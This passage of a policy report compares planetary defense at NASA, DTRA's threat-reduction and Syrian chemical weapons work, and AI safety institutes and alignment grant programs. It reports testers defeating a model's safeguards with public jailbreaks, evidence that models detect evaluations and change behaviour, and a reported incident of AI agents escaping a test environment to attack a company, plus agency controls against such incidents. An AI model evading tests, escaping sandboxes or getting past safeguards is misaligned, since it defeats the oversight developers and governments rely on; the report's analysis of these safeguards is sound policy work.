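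Much of the delay came from unstable funding. The project received $90 million in fiscal 2023, though NASA had expected it to need $174.2 million. The replanning that followed raised the estimated cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion and moved the launch from 2026 to 2028. NASA didn't commit to funding the final design and construction until November 2022, nearly two years after the deadline. The numerical target made the failure easy to see but didn't ensure that the telescope was funded in time.

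Together with the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, NEO Surveyor should provide the Minor Planet Center with ten times as much data on near-Earth objects as all other current sources combined, its director told Congress. Astronomers will then have to make follow-up observations with older telescopes to refine the new objects' orbits. But the instruments NASA uses for its surveys are more than 21 years old on average, and its main radar antenna for studying asteroids was due to close for maintenance from 2026 to 2028.

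### What DART tested

NASA's Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) tried the simplest way to deflect an asteroid: crashing a spacecraft into it. The spacecraft launched in November 2021 and hit Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one called Didymos, in September 2022. Astronomers could measure the effect by comparing how long Dimorphos took to orbit Didymos before and after the crash. The impact changed its orbit, making DART the first successful demonstration of asteroid deflection.

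The physics explains why one success doesn't settle what would happen elsewhere. To a first approximation,

change in asteroid's speed = β × (spacecraft's mass × impact speed) / asteroid's mass.

If the asteroid simply absorbed the spacecraft, β would equal 1. But the crash also throws rock backward out of the crater, which pushes the asteroid forward, so β can be larger. Its value depends on the asteroid's surface and internal structure, which may be hard to know in advance.

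A 500-kilogram spacecraft that hits a 60-meter asteroid at 6 kilometers a second would change the asteroid's speed by about 1.3 centimeters a second, if the asteroid has twice the density of water and β is 1. Over ten years, that would shift the asteroid about 4,200 kilometers, or two-thirds of Earth's radius. This estimate ignores the curve of the orbit, which can make the shift several times larger. If β is 3, the shift would be three times as large, or roughly Earth's diameter. With one year of warning instead of ten, either shift would be a tenth as large. The same spacecraft would move a 140-meter asteroid only about one-thirteenth as far, because that asteroid would have nearly 13 times the mass.

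DART showed that a spacecraft can find, hit and move one asteroid. It didn't show how far the same impact would move an asteroid with a different structure, or whether NASA could build and launch a suitable spacecraft after a real warning. In mid-2025 researchers were still studying the results. NASA hasn't demonstrated the alternatives, which include nuclear explosions and spacecraft that would gradually push or pull an asteroid off course.

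NASA also has no second test scheduled. The National Academies have recommended a mission to practice sending a spacecraft quickly to a small asteroid, but NASA's budget projections in mid-2025 left no room for new planetary defense missions after NEO Surveyor. Scientists could learn more about asteroid structure from Apophis, a 370-meter asteroid that will pass safely within 20,000 miles of Earth in April 2029. NASA planned to send an existing spacecraft to it, but the agency's fiscal 2026 budget request proposed canceling the mission.

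Peter Garretson, a defense strategist quoted in David's *NASA or the Space Force*, wants the military to take over planetary defense from NASA and develop a deflection system that is ready for use. Rusty Schweickart, a former Apollo astronaut, replies that other countries would suspect any military of serving its own national interest. Public trust matters because governments would have to act before they were sure. Schweickart expects deflection work to begin four to seven years before the predicted impact, when the chance of impact might be only one in 20. If 2024 YR4 had faded from view while its chance of impact was still 3 percent, and Webb had been unavailable, governments might have had to start building a spacecraft for an asteroid that would probably miss, or wait until 2028 and leave themselves only about four years.

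### The Inspector General's findings

In June 2025 the NASA Office of Inspector General credited the PDCO with making progress on a limited budget, including DART and the new warning procedures. But it concluded that the management problems it had found in 2014 largely remained. The PDCO's responsibilities had grown, while it still had only one full-time civil servant.

NASA already knew about the problem. In July 2023, its policy office drafted a study of how the agency organized planetary defense, but never released it because staff expected resistance from the science directorate and NASA's leaders. Two months later, the PDCO produced its own reorganization plan that included a deputy director and more administrative support, but nobody had acted on it by January 2025.

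Coordination was also weak. NASA's planetary defense strategy has eight goals and 42 actions, divided among several offices. Some of those offices didn't know they had a role, and others couldn't say which official was responsible. For four of the goals, the auditors found little or no way to measure progress. They cited the 140-meter target as an example of a good goal because it includes a quantity and a date.

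The office's position within NASA makes these problems harder to fix. Planetary defense shares a science budget with missions to explore Mars and other planets, and many scientists have regarded it as less valuable than exploration. The auditors thought attitudes were improving, partly because the National Academies had included planetary defense in their latest ten-year plan for planetary science. But they expected competition for money to continue, and planetary defense funding was due to fall after fiscal 2027 as work on NEO Surveyor winds down.

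The auditors made six recommendations. NASA agreed with five and partly agreed with the sixth, which concerned antenna time for receiving NEO Surveyor's data. It promised a suitable management structure and better coordination by March 2026. By November 2026, it promised to support NEO Surveyor's funding and to work with the National Science Foundation on the future of the older telescopes. It also promised a long-range plan by March 2027. NASA did not promise more staff in any of its written responses, and it qualified its commitment to NEO Surveyor by citing the need for "a balanced science portfolio".

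## How does DTRA join research with operations?

DTRA funds research on weapons of mass destruction, and its own staff inspect weapons sites, train foreign border guards and advise military commanders. BARDA and the PDCO leave most of their fieldwork to other organizations. Having researchers and field teams under one director should make it easier for inventions to reach the people who need them. In the best-documented example, from 2013 and 2014, DTRA had already paid for a machine to destroy chemical weapons when Syria agreed to give up its stockpile. A crew then used two of these machines on a ship to destroy about 600 metric tons of Syrian chemicals.

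### Four organizations in one

The Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA) opened on October 1, 1998, after a Defense Department reform plan merged two agencies and two programs, according to its *FY 2025 Agency Financial Report* (2025). The Defense Special Weapons Agency supplied expertise in nuclear weapons, and the On-Site Inspection Agency supplied people who checked compliance with arms-control treaties. The two programs were the science program for chemical and biological defense and Cooperative Threat Reduction (CTR), which helps other countries secure or destroy dangerous weapons and materials. In 2016 DTRA also absorbed an organization that worked to defeat improvised bombs.

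In fiscal 2025 DTRA had nine directorates. One ran research and development, another wrote the contracts, and others sent out treaty inspectors, managed CTR, supported the nuclear forces and worked with the military commands. On October 1, 2025, DTRA replaced this structure with "J-codes", numbered offices like those in a military headquarters. Research still has its own branch, whose departments include testing, nuclear technology, and chemical and biological technology, according to the agency's *DTRA Research and Development 101* (2026).

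DTRA has two roles within the department. As a defense agency, it runs programs that serve all the armed services. As a combat support agency, it helps the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American forces in a region or for a particular task.

DTRA combines research and operations in its work on deeply buried targets. Its engineers run weapons tests, and its specialists update the software that planners use to choose a weapon for a particular bunker. The specialists also attend planning conferences for the commands in Europe and the Indo-Pacific, where they can find out what the software gets wrong. This work helps the military carry out attacks as well as prevent them. DTRA also supports the American nuclear deterrent, so it is less purely protective than BARDA or the PDCO.

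### Paying other countries to disarm

CTR began with a 1991 law sponsored by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, as the Soviet Union was breaking up. Long-range Soviet nuclear weapons were in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, and none of the four could easily afford to move, guard or destroy them. The United States mostly supplied equipment and contractors instead of cash, which made it harder for a government to divert the aid to something else. It also signed agreements that let American officials check how the recipients used the equipment.

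The program's early results were unusually easy to count. It helped remove thousands of warheads from their missiles and destroy hundreds of the missiles, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up all the nuclear weapons on their territory. But removing a warhead from its missile does not dismantle it, and Russia kept a large arsenal.

The work in Russia also depended on Russia's continued consent. Russia let the main agreement lapse in 2013 and ended most of the remaining nuclear security work soon afterward. In fiscal 2025 DTRA still reported inspection activities under a separate agreement on reactors that produce plutonium.

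By 2013 CTR was already working outside the former Soviet Union. *Defense Threat Reduction Agency Historic and Unique Chemical Weapons Elimination Mission* (Chaney, 2021) reports that Congress allowed this in 2006 so that the program could help Albania. DTRA then supported the construction of an incinerator there, which destroyed 16 tons of chemical agent.

CTR's biological program now works with 25 countries, more than any other CTR program, compared with 16 for its program against smuggling, nine for chemical security and six for nuclear security. In fiscal 2025 the biological program finished renovating a high-security animal disease laboratory in Thailand, to make dangerous pathogens harder to steal or release by accident. In March 2026 DTRA helped present a framework for deterring biological weapons. The framework would use CTR to limit adversaries' access to pathogens and expertise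 (Tune, 2026, *DTRA, NDU Host High-Stakes Rollout of New Biological Weapons Deterrence Framework*).

The Cooperative Threat Reduction (CTR) program received $282.8 million for fiscal 2026, and the administration requested $221.3 million for 2027, according to the *Justification for Security Cooperation Program and Activity Funding* (2026) from the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense). The document doesn't break down the funding by type of threat, and the number of partner countries doesn't show where the money goes either.

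### A machine for weapons that Syria hadn't given up

By 2012 American officials feared that Syria's government would use its chemical weapons in the civil war or lose them to insurgents. *Eliminating Syria's Chemical Weapons* (Mauroni 2017) gives the fullest account of their response. Mauroni directed an Air Force center on unconventional weapons and had earlier managed research for DTRA. He reports that US Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East, formally stated in 2012 that it needed a way to destroy chemical weapons close to where troops found them. The machine therefore had a potential user before anyone designed it, but it had no site, and Syria had not agreed to hand over the chemicals.

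In August 2012 the Pentagon told DTRA to work out options. On December 27 an advisory committee asked the Army's Edgewood Chemical Biological Center, in Maryland, which technologies could destroy large amounts of liquid agent in a remote and possibly hostile place. The method had to be available within a year.

Officials who visited Edgewood suggested incineration. Feeney (2024) reports in *Army Marks 10-Year Anniversary of Syrian Chemical Agent Destruction* that Tim Blades, the head of Edgewood's field team, immediately rejected the idea because an incinerator would take too long to build and need too many people and supplies. He preferred hydrolysis, which uses hot water and a caustic compound to break the chemicals down into industrial waste. Most of Syria's deadliest material was DF, an ingredient of the nerve agent sarin. Water breaks DF down quickly but leaves an acid that operators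 have to neutralize.

The Army had already destroyed 1,621 tons of mustard agent by hydrolysis at a plant in Maryland. Blades writes in *Field Deployable Hydrolysis System Design and Deployment* that his team based the new machine on that plant and reused two of its surplus reactor vessels. They fitted everything into standard shipping frames, with spare components and color-coded connections, so a crew could start work within ten days of the equipment's arrival.

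DTRA provided the first $1.6 million on February 4, 2013. Eleven days later the Pentagon asked for a complete, deployable system and moved the deadline up from July 31 to July 1. The team demonstrated the machine on June 27. That day the technology passed to the Joint Program Executive Office, which manages the later development of chemical and biological defense equipment (Edgewood Chemical Biological Center, 2013). According to Mauroni, building and testing the prototype cost $10 million, all of which DTRA paid.

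On August 21 the Syrian military attacked Ghouta, near Damascus, with sarin and killed hundreds of people, perhaps more than 1,400. President Obama threatened military strikes, and Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons instead. When American negotiators in Geneva suggested using a portable machine, the Russians called it "totally impossible". After an American engineer took them through a diagram, a Russian expert on destroying chemical weapons agreed that the machine would work. The deal required Syria's weapons to be gone by June 30, 2014.

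The first plan was to put the machines just inside Syria, near the Jordanian border, but officials judged it politically unacceptable. Moving the chemicals to another country required special permission from the United Nations, because the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids its members to transfer such weapons. Even after permission came, Norway, Albania and at least six other countries refused to host the work, mainly because of public opinion. Officials had earlier dismissed using a ship as unrealistic, but in November they chose the *Cape Ray*, a government-owned cargo ship.

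Workers began installing two hydrolysis units on December 2, and the ship left Virginia on January 27, 2014. It reached Spain on February 13 and waited there more than four months while Syria missed its deadlines. It loaded the chemicals in Italy in early July. Between July 7 and August 17, the crew destroyed 580 tons of DF and 20 tons of mustard agent. Nobody had destroyed chemical weapons aboard a ship on the open sea before, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *The Cape Ray Signals Mission Complete* (2014). Syria had declared about 1,300 tons of chemicals in all, and commercial plants in Europe and the United States destroyed most of the rest.

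The operation involved many organizations, including the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the convention:

| Body | Main contribution |
|---|---|
| US Central Command | Stated the need for mobile equipment |
| DTRA | Paid for the first unit and for operations on the *Cape Ray* |
| Edgewood Chemical Biological Center | Led the design, installed the units and ran them at sea |
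| Joint Program Executive Office | Took over the technology after the first demonstration |
| US Maritime Administration | Provided the ship and coordinated its conversion |
| US Naval Forces Europe | Had overall responsibility for the mission at sea |
| OPCW | Trained Syrians to handle the chemicals and verified their destruction |
| Russia | Gave Syria equipment and transport to move chemicals to port |
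| Denmark and Norway | Shipped the chemicals out of Syria |
| Italy | Provided a port for the transfer to the *Cape Ray* |

DTRA mainly funded the work and helped organize it. Scott Crow, its project officer for Syria, told Chaney that the Edgewood team and the contractors on the ship deserved the credit. The closest link between developer and user was inside Edgewood, where the people who designed the machine also operated it.

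That link was useful when the equipment went wrong. Neutralizing the acid produced a clay-like sludge that filled the mixing vessels, and the crew couldn't flush it out. They bypassed the vessels by running hoses to storage tanks on deck, where they stirred the liquids with compressed air. The ship was also becoming top-heavy as it burned fuel stored low in its hull and waste accumulated higher up. The crew calculated that they would finish in time, but months later they found errors in the calculation and realized that the ship had been in danger of capsizing during the last week of the work. People who had only learned to follow a manual would probably have struggled to invent a new process at sea. But the project had skipped the formal operational testing that nearly all defense equipment goes through, and that testing might have revealed some of these problems on land.

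### What the early start saved

If the work had begun only on September 14, 2013, when the United States and Russia announced their agreement, and each step had taken as long as it actually did, the *Cape Ray* would have reached Spain around May 27, 2014, more than three months later than it did. Edgewood's team needed 182 days to get from the committee's request to a working prototype, installing the equipment and preparing the ship took 56 days, and the voyage took 17. Even if all the chemicals had been waiting, the 42 days of processing would have lasted until July 8, after the deadline.

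Syria was so late that the time saved may not have changed the final date. The last chemicals left Syria on June 23, so a ship that reached Spain in late May would still have had to wait. The prototype may have been more valuable in Geneva, where negotiators set a nine-month deadline that one former State Department official called "exactly on the borderline of being technically feasible and utterly insane." The prototype gave them a working method when they did so.

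The $10 million prototype was also cheap compared with the whole operation, which cost $400 million to $500 million by one estimate. Even if officials had expected only a one-in-ten chance of using it, it would have been worth building if it was worth more than $100 million when needed. That seems likely, since government estimates reported in the press in 2012 were that securing Syria's chemical sites by force could take 50,000 to 75,000 troops.

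Another attempt to prepare for the same problem went badly. In February 2012 the Pentagon activated a small standing headquarters, hosted by DTRA, to lead the work of eliminating other countries' weapons. According to Mauroni, it had too few dedicated staff and depended on civilian agencies for jobs those agencies had never agreed to do or practiced. The headquarters didn't lead the response in Syria, and the Pentagon later closed it. Putting planners and researchers in the same agency was evidently not enough. The hydrolysis project also had money, a deadline and a team that had done similar work.

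### Consent, secrecy and attacks that didn't happen

CTR can work only where a government lets it in. Syria agreed under the threat of military strikes, and the *Cape Ray* could destroy only what Syria had declared. In May 2015 inspectors found traces of the ingredients for sarin and VX, another nerve agent, at a military research site that Syria hadn't declared. Some analysts suspect that Syria kept 10 to 15 percent of its stockpile. In April 2017 a Syrian aircraft may have dropped a nerve agent bomb that killed more than 80 people. Mauroni still counts the operation as a success because it greatly reduced Syria's ability to use military-grade chemical weapons. That judgment is reasonable, but reducing this ability is a smaller achievement than disarmament. He also reports that most analysts don't expect the circumstances to recur, since the United States had time to prepare a solution for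 one stockpile before Syria agreed to disarm.

Secrecy makes DTRA's other work hard to judge. Its public list of accomplishments for fiscal 2025 includes "Performed complex cyber assessments" and "Assisted customers across the DoW", without giving numbers or results. Some of the details are presumably classified, but without them an outsider can't distinguish a secret success from routine activity. DTRA is more specific about the stations it runs to detect nuclear explosions. Its seismic and infrasound stations provided usable data 99 percent of the time, against a target of 98 percent. This is a good measure of whether the equipment works, but it doesn't show whether the stations deter anyone from testing a bomb.

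Even with full disclosure, Congress would still face the hardest measurement problem, which is that a decade without a catastrophic theft is very weak evidence that CTR works. Suppose the program cut the chance of such a theft from 2 percent a year to 1 percent. The chance of ten years without one would rise from about 82 percent (0.98^10) to about 90 percent (0.99^10), so a decade without a theft would be only about 1.1 times as likely if the program worked as if it did nothing.

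The program can measure intermediate results. In fiscal 2025 DTRA reported disposing of a million pounds of a missile fuel ingredient that a partner country had seized, which it says prevented the construction of several missiles. It also reported training 32 Moldovan border police to use radiation detectors. The disposal is the more convincing result because the ingredient is gone, while the training will prevent an attack only if a smuggler comes through and the officers catch him.

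### Which parts have an AI counterpart

DTRA's incident response work has the clearest parallel in AI safety. If an AI system escaped its permitted environment, or somebody stole a powerful model, a government could send specialists to help the company find out what happened and contain the damage. DTRA's Technical Support Groups train and exercise with military commands before an emergency, usually for a week or two at a time. An AI response team would need similar rehearsals with companies, and advance agreement on which of their systems it could enter.

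Protecting model weights, the numbers that store what an AI system has learned, resembles securing nuclear material. A public agency could pay for better security at AI companies and send teams to try to break in, as DTRA's cyber specialists do to defense networks. But unlike plutonium, weights can be stolen by copying them, which leaves the originals untouched. The company might not notice, and recovering one stolen copy wouldn't show that there were no others. An AI agency would therefore have to focus more on preventing the first theft.

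The Syrian case is most useful as a precedent for verification equipment. DTRA manages 32 American stations in the international network that monitors nuclear tests. The counterpart for AI might be hardware that lets one country check how another is using its most powerful chips without learning its commercial secrets. An agency could fund prototypes now, before any treaty requires them. If governments later began to negotiate, the engineers could show a skeptical delegation how the equipment worked, as the Americans did in Geneva.

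Other parts of DTRA's work have no real AI counterpart yet. OPCW inspectors could watch the *Cape Ray*'s crew destroy a known quantity of DF, but nobody can prove that a developer has deleted every copy of a model. No treaty gives international inspectors a right to enter AI companies or data centers, so a team like DTRA's treaty inspectors could enter only by invitation.

AI safety also has no equivalent of Central Command, a user with a standing duty to plan for emergencies and say what equipment it will need. A company's security team might do this for its own systems, but it would have little reason to prepare for an accident at a competitor or in another country.

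## What do AI safety institutes do, and what safety research do governments fund?

AI safety institutes test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, then report the results to the developer and to their own government. In Britain and the United States, they depend on developers to cooperate. Governments also fund research on making AI safer, mostly through grants, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs its own grant program. Neither Britain nor the United States seems to have a public body that would fund a promising safety tool until it works, buy it, and make sure someone installs it.

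### How an institute tests a model

Testing usually begins with an agreement on access. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, the predecessor of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), access to their major new models before and after public release (Brookings, *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role*, 2025). Early access is valuable because the developer can still change the model before the public uses it. An institute doesn't need permission to test a model that anyone can download, and CAISI has published evaluations of open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

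The testers then choose which abilities to measure and what to compare them with. In November 2024 the US institute published an evaluation of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, covering biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. The testers compared the model with its earlier version and with two OpenAI models, which helps to show whether a release would give criminals anything they can't already get. They found improved abilities in every area. They also got past the safeguards with already-public "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to defeat a model's refusals.

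That model is long out of date, and so are many of the tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a newer test, DualChem, which the company Scale AI developed with CAISI and announced in October 2026. Experts chose its 600 realistic chemistry questions, whose answers could be used for harmless or harmful purposes. The roughly 30 advanced models that Scale tested generally got about half of the questions right, and the best got about 67 percent. The models usually answered even when they identified a question as dual-use.

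Scale keeps the test data private because models score misleadingly well on questions they have already seen. But a score on written questions is only indirect evidence of whether a novice with an AI model could make something dangerous in a laboratory.

Tests of AI agents need many repeated runs because the same agent can behave differently each time. Suppose an institute gives an agent a job on a simulated computer network and watches for attacks on machines unrelated to the job. If the agent attacks in one run out of 100 on average, the chance of seeing no attacks is about 60 percent in 50 runs (0.99^50) and about 5 percent in 300 runs. Missing these attacks in testing matters for a popular product, since customers who ran the agent a million times could expect about 10,000 of them.

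More runs wouldn't help if the agent could detect the test and behaved well each time. In *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack*, the advocacy group ARI cites experimental evidence that models can detect evaluations and change their behavior. Even if an institute makes the simulation more realistic, it can't easily prove that the model didn't recognize it as a test.

Finally, the institute reports its findings, which the developer can use to strengthen the model's safeguards and officials can use to prepare for a new threat. The public may learn about the findings later or not at all. The US institute published its evaluation of OpenAI's o1 on December 18, 2024, thirteen days after OpenAI released the full model. The published report could not have affected the release, although private findings might have.

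### What the institutes cannot order

UK AISI and CAISI have no legal power to make a company hand over a model, to block its release or to order a repair. They also have no program to buy repairs themselves. If testers break a model's safeguards a week before its planned launch, the developer decides whether to delay.

Other safety agencies have more authority than AI safety institutes. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, compares CAISI with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets national safety standards. An AI safety institute does similar testing on AI models, but only if the developer gives it access.

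One reasonable argument for keeping the tests voluntary is that a company may be more open with testers who can't punish it. Another is that nobody yet knows how to write a good legal standard for many of the risks. Brookings points to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, which has tested facial recognition software since 2017. Companies submit their programs voluntarily, and NIST ranks the programs by how accurately they identify people of different sexes, ages and racial backgrounds. Customers use the rankings to choose between products, so a company with a good program gains from taking part.

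Frontier AI may not work the same way. Facial recognition customers want accuracy, which NIST measures, but many users of an AI model would not be the victims if it helped someone else make a weapon. Customers also can't respond to test results they never see. A developer would then lose little business by ignoring a poor result, and one that expected a poor result could decline the test.

The European Union's AI Act goes further. It lets the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them. The Commission can also require changes to a model, restrict it or have it withdrawn from the market, and it can fine companies that don't comply. The AI Office is therefore partly a regulator, but it has no duty to develop the missing defenses.

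The smaller national institutes more closely resemble the British and American ones. Japan's is part of a government technology agency, and much of its work is guidance and coordination. Singapore's is based at a university and concentrates on research and testing. Canada's, which shares the abbreviation CAISI with the American institute, supports safety research and helps fund the British grant program. The United States launched an international network in November 2024 to connect AI safety institutes, but sharing methods doesn't give any of them new powers at home.

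### Two institutes with different jobs

The British AI Security Institute describes itself as "a mission-driven research organisation". Its stated mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. An outsider could not easily tell when a government understood enough, so the institute would not count as a mission agency in the narrow sense. But its research program is wide and includes work on keeping AI systems under control even if they are somewhat misaligned, meaning they don't reliably pursue what their makers intended.

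CAISI has a narrower remit, at least on paper. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced CAISI's new name in 2025 in its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, and told it to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The department also told CAISI to compare American AI with adversaries' AI, help industry write voluntary standards, and defend American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation.

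| | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Place in government | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | NIST, in the Department of Commerce |
| Origin | Government decision | Commerce Department decision, 2023 |
| Access to unreleased models | By agreement with developers | By agreement with developers |
| Main work | Testing, advice to governments, research on solutions, grants | Testing, voluntary standards, comparisons with foreign AI |
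| Leadership | Interim director | Acting director, who also heads NIST |

Neither institute began with a law of its own. In March 2025 Brookings described the American one as temporary and urged Congress to make it permanent. Without a statute, a minister or secretary can quickly change an institute's purpose, as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did in 2025 without a vote in Congress. This flexibility can be useful when the technology changes every few months, but it also means developers and researchers can't count on an institute doing the same work in two years.

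UK AISI is also close to its government. For example, its chief technology officer is the prime minister's AI adviser. That closeness should help its findings reach people who can act on them, but could make an embarrassing finding harder to publish.

Both institutes also have reasons to stay on good terms with companies. They need the companies' models, and some companies give money to UK AISI's grant program. Lutnick made CAISI industry's main point of contact for testing within the US government, and in the same statement he promised that it would "enhance U.S. innovation". CAISI therefore has to both criticize American models and help them succeed abroad. These aims are compatible when buyers want secure products, but they conflict when a bad result would help a foreign competitor.

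### CAISI loses its public voice

The 2025 renaming changed CAISI's purpose, but the center continued to publish findings, including an evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro on May 1, 2026. A month later the White House gave the most sensitive testing to other agencies.

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as an effort to protect government systems from AI-enabled threats and to work with companies on AI security. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, these agencies would also decide when a model was capable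 enough to count as a "covered frontier model".

They would also design a voluntary framework for early access. A developer could give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by the lobbying firm BGR. BGR also found that the signed version added the Commerce Secretary to the officials whom the agencies must consult. So CAISI's department had some influence over the process but did not lead it.

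Stanciuc (2026) reported on August 4 in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House had completed the framework. Companies may feel some pressure to take part. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), the law firm Skadden advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days and suggested that the voluntary arrangement could become the basis for stronger federal oversight.

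By the time the framework was ready, CAISI had reportedly lost permission to publish. The Wall Street Journal reported on June 9 that the White House was tightening its control over CAISI. Later that month, Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to two senior White House officials about reports that CAISI had been directed to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. He asked them to let it publish where possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

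An institute has reason to keep some details secret, but it doesn't need to withhold every result. A detailed report on what a new model can attack might help an attacker, and developers can tune their models to a published test. Under the June order, the NSA director decides when to share the classified assessments with developers and researchers, so a company could hand over its model and learn little about what the government found.

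ABC News reported in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. The government had hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Two anonymous former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could soften findings to suit the technology industry. Others think the connection could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, has asked policymakers to give CAISI both.

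CAISI still publishes some guidance. By October it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". On October 16 it joined the NSA and CISA in publishing ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test powerful agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes them in detail.

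The practices deal with "control incidents", in which an agent does something significant that nobody instructed it to do and breaks through its operator's limits. One such incident had become public in July, when OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agencies advise developers to block agents' access to the internet except for approved addresses, and to place decoys that reveal when an agent has gone where it shouldn't. They also advise developers to check after an incident that monitoring and shutdown systems work before restarting the agents.

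This practical advice shows that CAISI now works on loss of control as well as the misuse risks Lutnick named in 2025, but developers can ignore it. The agencies also recommend that companies share details of incidents with the public as early as feasible, where appropriate, although CAISI has stopped releasing its own test results.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced another body, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes it as a task force that coordinates federal work on AI, which suggests it is not an operational agency. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who directs the Office of Personnel Management.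 They report to Trump and his chief of staff. All four have other demanding jobs, and Trump announced no budget for the group.

Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force adopted its charter on October 15. It is supposed to decide within 120 days how the government should handle AI. If the count starts from the charter's adoption, the deadline is February 12, 2027. The task force has asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of AI models. Michael is to build a system for companies to report breaches and other incidents.

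The group did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting. Its charter calls for recommendations on how the government can respond better "under existing authorities", according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. The group could still have some leverage through its members, since the FTC can sue companies for deceiving consumers and the Pentagon can choose whose AI it buys. The leaders were presumably relying on powers like these when they warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports of incidents, because they had no new penalty to threaten.

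The task force also oversees the White House accord that six technology companies signed in September. On December 3, officials met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic and agreed on a timetable. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of 2026. By January 31, 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for internal controls and will aim to have a board committee review their compliance.

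These commitments could improve checks inside the companies. But each company will hire its own auditor, and in November the administration had not yet explained how it would monitor the accord. The task force could become useful for coordinating an emergency response, but it has no known funding for developing a defense, and Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes that the task force will not function as a research laboratory.

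### Grants for alignment research

UK AISI's Alignment Project is the clearest example of a government institute paying others to look for solutions. The government launched it in July 2025 with just over £15 million. By February 2026, after OpenAI and Microsoft had joined, it had over £27 million for 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That works out to an average grant of about £450,000, and grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million.

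The money supports research on making AI systems behave as their makers intend and on keeping them under human oversight. Applicants can come from fields as different as computer science and cognitive science. UK AISI's researchers advise the grantees, and the project can provide computing power that a university team might not be able to afford. Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million in computing credits at the launch, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

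OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon also support the project, along with public agencies in Britain, Canada and Australia and several philanthropic funds. The companies have good reason to help because they may eventually use the results. OpenAI's Mia Glaese also argued that the field needs independent teams to test different assumptions. Company money lets the project fund more research than the public budget could alone.

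A company that funds safety research might prefer work that makes its present approach look safe to work that exposes a basic flaw in it. An expert advisory board leads the project, but the government did not say in its announcements what part, if any, donors play in choosing grants. OpenAI's fifth of the money doesn't give it control, and there is no public evidence that it has influenced a decision. The risk would grow if the project came to depend on company donations. UK AISI also tests models from some of the same companies, so it could reassure people by publishing rules that keep donors out of both grant decisions and evaluations.

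The project's future is uncertain. In February the government promised a second round for that summer. In *The Alignment Project*, the AI Security Institute now tells applicants that the program is closed and that a similar one is unlikely in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants. A university team that hired people for the first round can't plan on a second. NASA's asteroid surveys have had a related problem, because short grants did not pay for training the next generation of staff.

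### ARIA, DARPA and the National Science Foundation

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British funder of ambitious research, helps pay for the Alignment Project and also runs its own program, Safeguarded AI, which aims to develop mathematically rigorous assurances about what an AI system will do. A proof could cover every situation that fits its assumptions, not just the ones someone thought to test.

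Stating those assumptions is the hard part. Engineers may be able to prove that a controller keeps a power grid within safe limits if the grid behaves as their model predicts. It's much harder to define "harm" for an assistant that writes software and talks to strangers. The first users of this research will therefore probably be operators of well-understood physical systems, and even they would have to trust the model the proof depends on.

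In the United States, DARPA announced a program called AI Forge in 2026. ARI treats it as a sign that the Trump administration accepts the national security case for AI assurance, meaning methods for showing that an AI system is reliable and safe enough for a given use. The armed forces are the natural users, as they are for much of DARPA's research. This gives AI Forge an advantage over an ordinary university grant, because the Pentagon could also buy the resulting systems. But the military may not need the same things as the public. It might pay for a drone that resists enemy tampering and have less interest in a monitor for a consumer chatbot.

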